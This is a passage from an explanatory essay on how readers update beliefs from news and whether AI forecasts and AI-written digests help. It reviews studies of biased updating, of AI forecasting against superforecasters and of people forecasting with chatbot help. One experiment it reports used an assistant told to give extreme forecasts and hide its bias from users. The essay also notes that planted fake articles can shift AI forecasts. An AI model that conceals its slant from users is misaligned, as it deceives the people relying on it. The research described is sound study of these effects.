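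The pattern was stronger among participants who did worse on a short reasoning test and among those who followed the news less. When participants could pay to see more cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. If readers choose news in the same way, a digest can help them by leaving out minor stories.

### When the pattern breaks

Augenblick and colleagues expect exceptions to this pattern. People may ignore very weak news, or they may not know in which direction it should move their beliefs. A reader who knows little about central banks might not see that poor jobs data make a rate cut more likely. Someone unsure of the direction tends to stay near their prior, so the theory predicts underreaction.

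This creates a risk for digests that give only a direction. Suppose a digest adds "this makes a cut more likely" to a minor story. Readers who would have ignored the story now know which way to move their beliefs but not how far, and people overreact to weak evidence under those conditions.

How people weigh news also depends on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the hidden state that produced it and overreacted when forecasting what would happen next. After a company reports a good quarter, for example, a reader might raise their opinion of how well it is run too little and their forecast for the next quarter too much. Digests that help people forecast may therefore have more overreaction to correct than the card experiments suggest.

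A news story also has several features that affect its strength. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose that people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to it. Insensitivity to one feature produces the usual pattern, but people who are insensitive to several can become too sensitive to another and overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The paper's experiments support this model.

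An election poll shows how this might happen. Its strength as evidence depends on the size of the lead, the number of people polled and the pollster's record. A reader who notices only the lead might overreact to a large one in both a tiny poll and a good poll. Printing the sample size and the pollster's record beside the lead might solve this problem, but telling the reader to be less excited by weak news wouldn't.

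Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for many errors people make when updating their beliefs in one laboratory experiment and found all of them, in combinations that varied from person to person. A digest that toned down every story to suit the average reader would worsen the errors of readers who already react too little.

### Neglecting the starting point

People can also give too little weight to their prior, an error called *base-rate neglect*. Benjamin's main conclusion about updating is that people underweight both new evidence and priors. These errors can partly cancel out, so correcting only one is risky.

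Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this year, and a report of heavy losses has a likelihood ratio of 10. The correct probability of failure after the report is 17%. A reader might give the prior only 80% of its proper weight (measured in log odds, the scale on which evidence adds up) and also underreact to the report as the card players did, treating a ratio of 10 as about 5.3. This reader would reach 19%, which is nearly right. If a digest prints the ratio and the reader uses the full 10 but still underweights the prior, the answer rises to 31%.

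The 80% is invented, and base-rate neglect isn't always so severe. In the second card experiment and the basketball experiment, people gave priors about 98% of their proper weight on average, although the neglect was clearer when the evidence was strong. Both experiments clearly showed people the prior, but a news story about a troubled bank usually doesn't mention how few banks fail, so a digest that prints the strength of the evidence should print the base rate next to it.

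### Counting the same news twice

Suppose the reader who correctly moved from 30% to 46% on the weak jobs data sees the same data in a digest the next morning and doubles the odds again, raising the probability to 63%. The first update improves the expected Brier score by 0.026 and the second worsens it by 0.029, so the reader would have done slightly better by reading neither the original news nor the digest.

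*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping sources as independent, and experiments have found it in several settings, including financial decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effect on people who get help from an AI. In the model, the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues. The person knows how reliable each source is but doesn't realize that they have already used some of the AI's clues. The important quantity is the *overlap*, λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already had.

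To apply this to a digest, suppose a reader is estimating next month's unemployment rate. Each news report is an equally noisy measurement of it, and we can choose units in which a single report has an expected squared error of 1. The reader's background knowledge is worth four reports, and the reader has read four more. With the equivalent of eight reports, the expected squared error is 1/8, or 0.125. The digest then gives a single estimate based on four reports. The reader counts these as four new ones and believes the total, *T*, is now twelve. If *a* is the number of reports behind the digest, the model gives

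expected squared error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error if all twelve reports were separate, and the second is the error added by overlap. If the reader has already seen three of the digest's four reports, λ is 0.75 and the error is 1/12 + (2 × 0.75 × 4)/144 = 0.083 + 0.042 = 0.125, which is no lower than before they read the digest.

| Digest's reports already read | Error if the reader double-counts | Error if the reader allows for the overlap |
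|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.111 | 0.107 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.139 | 0.125 |

(Without the digest, the error is 0.125.)

More generally, Amin and colleagues prove that the AI always helps if the overlap, λ, is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if *a* is greater than (2λ − 1) times the information the person already had, measured in reports. In the example this threshold is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so a digest based on four reports neither helps nor hurts.

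A better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If the AI keeps drawing at random from the same pool of information, the person will already know about the same share of what it finds, however much it reads. By this reasoning, a digest built from the day's most prominent stories will largely repeat what keen news readers know, whichever AI system writes it. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. More simply, a digest could mark each item as new or as a repeat of earlier news.

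The model is purely theoretical and assumes the worst case, in which the person ignores the overlap completely. Many readers will recognize yesterday's jobs report when they see it again. They are less likely to notice the overlap when a digest gives only a probability. If it says a rate cut is 55% likely, the reader can't tell whether that figure already reflects the jobs data.

### Missing that separate clues add up

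Readers can also make the opposite mistake of failing to combine separate pieces of evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* illustrates this with a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. The tests provide independent evidence. How likely is the trait in a baby who tests positive on both?

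The answer is 98.3%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 231. Test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives posterior odds of about 58 to 1.

In surveys of students at two universities, almost nobody came close to the correct answer. Most of the students read that the trait occurred in "a very small proportion" of newborns. If that means up to 5%, the correct answer is at least 91%, but only 3% of the 93 people who saw the 70% and 20% figures answered that high. A fifth averaged the two figures to get 45%, and others chose the higher figure or multiplied the two to get 14%. Only a fifth answered above 70%, although two positive results must be stronger evidence than one. The students had no financial incentive to be accurate, but Piccione and Rubinstein report that the correct answer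 also surprised many of their colleagues.

They describe the two results as weak signals of a rare event. A positive result on test B is very strong evidence, since it raises the chance of the trait from 1% to 20%, but it looks weak because the baby still probably doesn't have the trait. The students were given posteriors, which don't show on their own how strong the evidence is. In another version of the question, 20% of newborns had the trait. A positive result on test B is then no evidence either way, because it leaves the chance at 20%, and the correct answer is 70%. Only 17% gave that answer, and some of them may have only picked the higher number.

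A digest that prints a target probability for each story invites readers to average the targets, even when the stories are unrelated. Suppose that, taken alone, one story implies a 20% chance of a bank failure and an unrelated story implies 70%. Readers who average the two will miss a near-certain failure. Averaging is right for two reports of the same story. If both imply a 46% chance of a rate cut, the average is still 46%, while multiplying the likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice. The right method depends on whether the stories share evidence, which the digest's publisher is better placed to know than its readers. It would be safer for the publisher to group related stories and print one combined strength for each group.

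### What happens when people are told the strength

In the card experiments, participants had all the numbers they needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. For example, when one deck of 337 cards had 202 diamonds and the other had 135, they could divide 202 by 135 to get a ratio of about 1.5 for a diamond. They still didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong cards. But when the two decks were identical, 96% of the answers were exactly 50%. People can recognize worthless evidence when it is obvious, so "this changes nothing" may be the easiest useful message for a digest to get across.

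The closest tests of telling people the likelihood ratio come from research on juries, because forensic scientists in some countries report their findings this way. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, asked 494 people to read a summary of a theft trial. An expert gave evidence of low, moderate or high strength against the defendant, and stated that strength either as a number or in words. Participants reported their belief in the defendant's guilt before and after the expert's evidence, so the researchers could compare the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. A second experiment, with 411 people, added evidence in the defendant's favor.

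Participants' beliefs moved much less than Bayes' rule required. Describing the strength of the evidence in words or in numbers had broadly similar effects, except when the evidence against the defendant was weak. Many participants then became *less* convinced of guilt, although the expert had said the evidence slightly supported it. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the expert used words. It probably occurs because people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, so they take weak evidence as a sign that the case is poor.

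A 2014 follow-up experiment by the same group, with 404 participants, compared numbers, words, a table and a visual scale. Numbers produced changes in belief closest to what the expert intended and protected best against the weak evidence effect.

The type of evidence matters as well as the wording. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) presented 541 people with evidence of either a DNA match or a shoeprint match. The expert gave a likelihood ratio, a verbal equivalent, or the probability that a random person would match. Verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but they reflected the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the random-match probability.

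Thompson and Newman also compared the answers with a version of Bayes' rule that allowed for laboratory mistakes and planted evidence. By that standard, people gave DNA about the right weight and shoeprints too little. If an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching by coincidence but a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching through a laboratory mistake, the true likelihood ratio is about 1,000, not a million. A juror who moves much less than the expert's number implies may be reasonably allowing for error. Readers of an AI digest have at least as much reason to allow for mistakes in its numbers, so researchers testing a digest shouldn't count every failure to follow them as an error of reasoning.

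The advice to use numbers probably applies to news too. Phrases such as "weak support for a rate cut" are risky because a reader who expected better evidence might lower their estimate of the chance of a cut. Most news is weak evidence, so a digest would face this problem daily. The finding that people move too little is harder to apply to news. A typical news story might have a ratio between 1 and 3, while forensic ratios can run into the thousands or millions, where we would also expect underreaction based on the card experiments. The jury studies also can't show whether the ratios made beliefs more accurate, because an invented trial has no true outcome to compare them with.

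A digest could also calculate the updated belief for readers. Benjamin lists doing people's calculations for them as one of three general ways to reduce such errors, alongside training them and presenting the problem differently. The digest could print the correct posterior for a few common priors next to the strength of the news, or let readers enter their own prior and show them the result.

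## Can AI tell how much a piece of news should move a forecast?

Readers who multiply their odds by a printed strength will become more accurate only if the number is roughly right. In a daily digest, an AI system would have to estimate that number, and this takes a different skill from forecasting. On the day after the weak jobs data, a system could correctly give a rate cut a 46% chance by looking up a market price, even if it couldn't estimate how much the jobs data had changed that chance. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. There is much less evidence on how well AI judges how far a single story should move a forecast, and most of it comes from small or old models.

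### AI against the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. Half the questions in ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so a real gap is more plausible for them. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI system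 had done before.

This happened a little earlier than projected. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a separate contest between a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the averages.

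| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. For a score of −0.26, the figure is 99.7%, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The Pros still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

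In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), an experienced forecaster, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, and says he now thinks they are close. He has an interest because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but that summer's Metaculus Cup supports his view. When he wrote, AI held five of the top ten places in this open tournament, including first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The strongest systems are specialized, though, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which a news digest may well use, are about six months behind them.

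### What the superforecasters object to

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published *Not So Fast* in reply to the ForecastBench announcement. *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered once and mostly alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, so comparing their scores with the human ones depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In an earlier Good Judgment post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster argues that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

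The Metaculus contest partly addresses this because its bots compete against live Pros. According to Metaculus, the Pros had three days for each question in the spring season and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Good Judgment said in July that the Pros had always won the contest "by a large margin," but the 2026 margins are too small to distinguish from zero. The contest's questions resolve within months, however, so neither test shows much about long-range forecasts.

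The company also doubts that the market questions test judgment. Some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on data that a machine can look up. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it may have done little more than repeat them.

Good Judgment cites as support a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters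 had better judgment, because a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006 on the Brier score.

### What copying the market price would score

Copying is easy and hard to detect, but the score it would get is simple to calculate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates it for ForecastBench's market questions. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The results below are from August 2026.

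| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which lack the tools that competitors use, did barely better than a coin flip when they weren't given the price. They did much better when they were given it, but would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. About three quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored no higher than they would have by copying the price.

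Dominus also tested 527 entries one at a time and found 442 significantly worse than the market and, after allowing for the number of tests, none demonstrably better. This comparison is tougher than the article describes, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the newer price when considered alone, which is fair because other people had singled them out weeks before. But the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

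So the best AI system adds some information to the market price, while most entries would have done at least as well by copying the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company's paper from June, reported a similar result for leading models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such profits don't contradict the ForecastBench results, because a trader can search hundreds of markets and bet only where the price looks wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question.

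Where a market exists for a question, its price may give a publisher a better target probability than an ordinary chatbot would.

### From two forecasts to a strength

An AI system that forecasts well could, in principle, also estimate the strength of a story. For example, before the jobs data come out, it would forecast the chance of a rate cut, and then the chance of a cut if the data turn out weak. If those forecasts are 30% and 46%, weak data would double the odds of a cut, so a story reporting weak data has a strength of 2.

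The second answer is a *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event given another. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, so better evidence may come within months.

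Digests avoid one difficulty that Alexander describes. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would *cause*, and a conditional forecast can mislead it. For example, a party may win an election because the economy is bad, and if the economy then stays bad, the party's win will have predicted a bad economy without causing it. A reader of news usually needs only the conditional forecast, since weak jobs data can be good evidence of a coming rate cut whether or not they cause it.

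### Comparing AI's updates with a crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured updating directly. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasters. They treated each comment on a question as a sign that news might have arrived, searched for articles from the previous week, and chose the one closest in meaning to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

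A model then answered each question twice, first with the question's opening date and no news, then with the story's date and headline text. The researchers compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the crowd's forecast between the same dates. They used the crowd's forecast because the outcome is a poor guide to what anyone should have believed while the question was still open.

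The direction score was the share of cases in which the model's forecast and the crowd's both rose, both fell or both stayed unchanged. The main measure for size was the average squared difference between the two changes. The table shows agreement on direction for three small "reasoning" models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate its larger R1 model.

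| Model | With the latest story | With all stories so far |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 26% |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 32% |
| R1-Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 30% |

The ordinary Qwen and Llama models used for comparison reached 22% to 26% agreement with the latest story, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Agreement rose to 47% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one when the researchers asked directly whether the story should move the forecast up, down or not at all, instead of asking for probabilities. The models' changes typically differed in size from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points.

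Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models moved far too little. That may be right, since the two larger models strongly favored "still" when asked outright, but the measures of size can't establish it and deserve less trust than the results on direction. A squared difference is the same whether a model moves 15 points too little or 15 points too far. The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one headline, so a model that gave the headline its proper weight would often seem to move too little compared with people responding to weeks of news. And before comparing the two, the researchers put the crowd's probabilities through a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%.

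The two larger models agreed less with the crowd when they were given every story instead of only the latest, even though this brought their information closer to the crowd's. They became more likely to report a change when the crowd's forecast had not moved. When asked directly, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 such cases, compared with 221 when it had only the latest story. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new stories equal weight, or that the longer text distracted them. Counting repeated coverage of one development as several developments would have the same effect, but the study did not test these explanations. Adding the crowd's forecast to the instructions didn't help either.

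The largest of these models has eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026. The study is more useful as a design for researchers to repeat than as a guide to what current systems do.

### When news makes forecasts worse

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), a study from November 2025, tested four larger models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question appeared. Adding up the results by subject gives these totals.

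| Model | Right without news | Right with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 of 150 | 99 of 150 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |

News helped GPT-5, the newest of the four, and hurt the other three, but chance could easily produce differences this small. The effect of news varied more by subject. Across the four models, correct answers on finance rose from 47 to 59 out of 100 with news, while those on entertainment fell from 63 to 49. But these figures come from only 25 questions per subject, each answered by all four models.

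The study's Brier scores are less usable. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics without news, but it was right on 22 of the 25 questions, and a forecaster who is on the right side that often can't score worse than 0.34. The instructions required a "yes" or "no" followed by a confidence, but didn't explain what the confidence referred to, so some answers of "no, 90% sure" were probably scored as a 90% chance of yes.

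Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and identified three ways in which news made forecasts worse. The first is *recency bias*, giving the latest headlines too much weight against longer experience. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, which it was not. Without news, a model put the probability at 34%, on the grounds that the index was having trouble passing 6,000. After reading news excerpts about record highs and optimistic analysts, it raised the probability to 54%, as if the excerpts had a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

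*Rumor anchoring* means treating talk of an event as if it were the event. In one case, a model gave a 15% chance that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines from April and May that called such a rise likely, it raised that chance to 65%. This change implies a likelihood ratio of more than 10 for the headlines, even though they reported only what might happen and the question required an actual policy by the deadline.

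In *definition drift*, news changes how the model interprets the question. When asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic program and answered yes. A news search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to no.

Only the trucking mistake is certainly an error, because the confusion over MATS would have been wrong however the question resolved. The share index may have been a reasonable update that was unlucky, and picking examples in which a right answer became wrong will always turn up some of these. A digest is likely to make the MATS kind of error because it has to match each story with the question it bears on. If it picks the wrong question, a correct estimate of how much the story should move that question's forecast is useless.

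### More articles, higher forecasts

Ten excerpts about a possible event may also raise a model's forecast simply because they are about that event. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found this pattern in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions. Only 15% of the events happened. The average forecast was 20% when the system found no articles and 46% when it found three to five.

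Some of that rise could be justified, because events that attract coverage may be more likely to happen. But when the same model answered the same 500 questions with and without access to news, its forecasts were also higher with access.

| Forecast | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen, with articles | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen, with stricter instructions and fewer articles | 39% | 0.184 |
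| Hermes, no articles | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes, with articles | 48% | 0.226 |
| 15% for every question | 15% | 0.127 |

With articles, calibration became much worse, and Qwen scored the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. Yet the articles did contain useful information, because both models got a little better at discrimination, or telling events that happened from events that didn't. For a random pair with one of each, the chance that Qwen gave the event that happened a higher probability rose from 71% to 72% with articles, and for Hermes it rose from 72% to 75%.

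That is preferable, since calibration is the easier of the two to repair. Much of the damage disappeared when the stricter instructions in the third row told Qwen to stress base rates and discount speculation, and the system kept only the most relevant articles. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median also helped, improving Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang suspect that the model treats anything on the topic as strong evidence, much as people overreact to weak signals. News coverage may add to the problem, because reporters write about a merger when someone proposes it but seldom on the many days when nothing happens. Fake articles planted among the real ones can also move such forecasts.

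The study also shows that a weak story's strength is hard to measure. When Lu and Zhang ran the basic Qwen forecaster twice, changing only the random seed, its answers differed by six percentage points on average. A random shift from 50% to 56% looks the same as the effect of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is as strong as the evidence in many news stories. A publisher who measures a story's strength by comparing forecasts made with and without it will need to average many runs of each, and averaging won't remove an error that all the runs share.

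### What 2026 models do with evidence

Chai and colleagues came closest to testing this skill in 2026 models, using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The AI agents searched the web, so the study measures how they handled a whole body of evidence rather than a single story. GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.205, Kimi-K2.6 0.172 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.153, compared with 0.134 for the market (lower is better).

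The researchers also examined 150 records of agents working on 30 live questions. They found agents overstating evidence and changing their probabilities without enough support. GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. It put more than 80% on one side in about a third of its forecasts, and was right in 79% of those. The market was that confident more often, and was right in 95% of those cases. Agents that made reasoning errors were on the right side about as often as agents that made none, so a publisher can't conclude from a few good outcomes that an AI weighs news properly.

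Better handling of evidence improved the forecasts. Agents usually keep everything they read in one long text. Chai and colleagues instead had the agent stop after each line of research, write down its current probability, its reasons and the facts it had found, and continue from those notes alone. This lowered Qwen3.6's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193 without additional training. Training that included penalties for unsupported jumps in probability lowered it further, to 0.147. All the questions came from a single week, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

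The 2026 agents' forecasts also generally improved between the first set of notes and the last. In one case, about Airbnb's share price, the agent revised its forecast after checking whether a reported high fell within the question's dates. This overall improvement doesn't establish that any single step was the right size, because a step that goes too far can cancel an earlier one that fell short. A digest that prints a strength beside each story would need every step to be about the right size.

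## Do people forecast better with AI help?

Good estimates in a digest don't help readers who ignore or misuse them. Researchers have studied how people use AI help by letting them consult a chatbot, then scoring their forecasts once the outcomes were known. The results conflict. In the largest experiment, people who consulted a strong chatbot made errors about a quarter smaller than people who consulted a weak one. In another, executives became less accurate after consulting ChatGPT. None of these experiments tested a news digest, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what each one compared.

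### Nearly a thousand people and six numbers

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited people online and asked them on November 21, 2023, to forecast six numbers that would be known around the end of that year. These were the level of a share index of American transport companies, the Bitcoin network's computing power (its "hash rate"), the price of a dollar in rubles, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December, the number of commercial flights in operation on New Year's Eve, and the number of AI papers posted to a preprint site in December. Participants earned $5, and the most accurate had a chance of another $100.

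Each participant was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, one of the best models of the time. The "good" assistant was told to forecast like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and stating its uncertainty. The "biased" assistant was told to ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no doubt and hide all this from the user. The control group got an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast. Everyone had to send at least one message and could then use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

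The final analysis covers 991 people. Error is the distance between each answer and the true number, scaled so that the six questions are comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. It is strange that the good assistant didn't clearly help people more, because when the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the good one was closer to the truth on all six questions.

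The Bitcoin question explains most of the puzzle. Participants had to give the hash rate in trillions of calculations per second, and the correct answer was in the hundreds of millions. Many may have given Bitcoin's price instead, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars. The median answer among users of the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and these users were less than half as likely to give a number that could have been the price. They did better on this question because more of them answered on the right scale.

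Without the Bitcoin question, the average error is 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant (a 41% reduction) and 0.47 with the biased one (a 29% reduction). The good assistant is significantly better than the biased one. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so the analysis offers a plausible explanation of the result but doesn't test it.

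### Did people learn more than the right order of magnitude?

If confusion about scale determined the result on one question, it may have affected the others too. Perhaps the main thing people got from either assistant was a rough idea of how big the answer should be. As a partial check, the table compares each assistant's own forecast on each question with the change in its users' average error, relative to the control group.

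| Question | Good assistant's forecast | Its users' errors | Biased assistant's forecast | Its users' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 6% too low | −26% | 13% too high | −54% |
| Arrivals by sea | 20% too high | −52% | 471% too high | −4% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | +6% | 57% too high | −26% |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | −62% | 46% too high | −92% |
| AI papers | 55% too low | −56% | 322% too high | −31% |
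| Dollar in rubles | 15% too low | −19% | 70% too high | +16% |

On the flights question, the good assistant's forecast was almost exactly right and the biased one's was 46% too high, yet users of the biased assistant had much smaller errors. This makes sense if the average errors depend mostly on a few absurd answers and the biased assistant's users gave fewer of them, but it makes little sense if people benefited by learning a precise number. The researchers capped extreme errors, but a capped error can still be many times larger than a typical one. They note that the biased assistant's advantage came mostly from its users having fewer errors at the cap.

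This explanation also fits the questions where the biased assistant did badly. Its forecast of arrivals by sea was nearly six times too high, and its users gained almost nothing. Its forecast of the price of a dollar in rubles was only 70% too high but did harm. Most people who know or look up that price won't be wrong by a factor of ten, so there was little confusion about scale to clear up. The question about AI papers fits less well, because the biased assistant's forecast was more than four times too high and its users still did better than the control group, perhaps because the control group's answers were even further off.

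Medians provide a better test because a few absurd answers can't move them. Without the Bitcoin question, the median errors averaged 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The typical user of the biased assistant therefore did much worse than the typical member of the control group, even though that assistant reduced the mean error by 29%. The good assistant reduced both the mean and the median errors. Most of the benefit in this experiment seems to have come from preventing absurd answers, and a smaller part from good advice.

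The Bitcoin hash rate result still doesn't fit. The good assistant's forecast was within a factor of two of the truth, but its users did no better than the control group. They may not have asked for a number, or may not have trusted the one they got. The biased assistant's instructions required it to give a number with every forecast and argue for it confidently, which could have made the scale harder for its users to miss.

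A digest could provide the same benefit by printing last month's figure beside any story about a quantity. But the reductions of 24% and 28% don't apply to questions such as whether a bank will cut rates, because a reader who answers in percentages can't confuse units and be wrong by a factor of 100,000. The main results also don't measure calibration, since participants gave single numbers instead of probabilities.

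### What a weaker chatbot leaves open

Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a chatbot so that everyone would put in similar effort. Otherwise, the control group might have rushed through the questions, making the assistants look better than they were. But this meant that nobody in the experiment worked without AI. The researchers acknowledge that their assistants could have made people forecast worse than they would have alone, though they think this unlikely. Later papers sometimes leave out the control group's chatbot. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), for example, describes the result as an improvement over people completing the tasks alone.

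The control group's chatbot was also weaker than the others and gave no forecasts, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. A strong model that gave no numerical forecasts might have helped just as much as the others, or not at all.

The more serious limit in applying the study to news digests is that the assistants had no internet access. GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, seven months before the experiment, so it could provide background knowledge and reasoning but not recent news, which is most of what a digest contains.

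The experiment found no sign that AI helps weaker forecasters most, although studies of consultants, programmers and call-center workers had suggested it would. The more skilled half of the participants benefited as much as the less skilled half, but the researchers judged skill from just three short questions.

### Three hundred executives and one share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Çelebi (2025) describes the design in a trade-press report, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Everyone saw a chart of the recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to consult ChatGPT on their own and the rest to discuss the share in small groups without AI. Finally,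 everyone made a second forecast.

People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion groups' revised forecasts were more accurate.

Because everyone forecast twice, the experiment measures changes in individual accuracy, which Schoenegger et al.'s design could not. But it had no group that only reconsidered and answered again. It also can't separate the effect of consulting AI from the effect of being kept away from colleagues.

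The bigger problem is that all 300 people forecast the same share price over the same month, so there is only one outcome to check their forecasts against. The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts and became less accurate, while the group that talked to colleagues lowered its forecasts and became more accurate, so the price probably ended below most of the forecasts. If the price had ended well above them, the same conversations would have made ChatGPT look helpful and colleagues look harmful.

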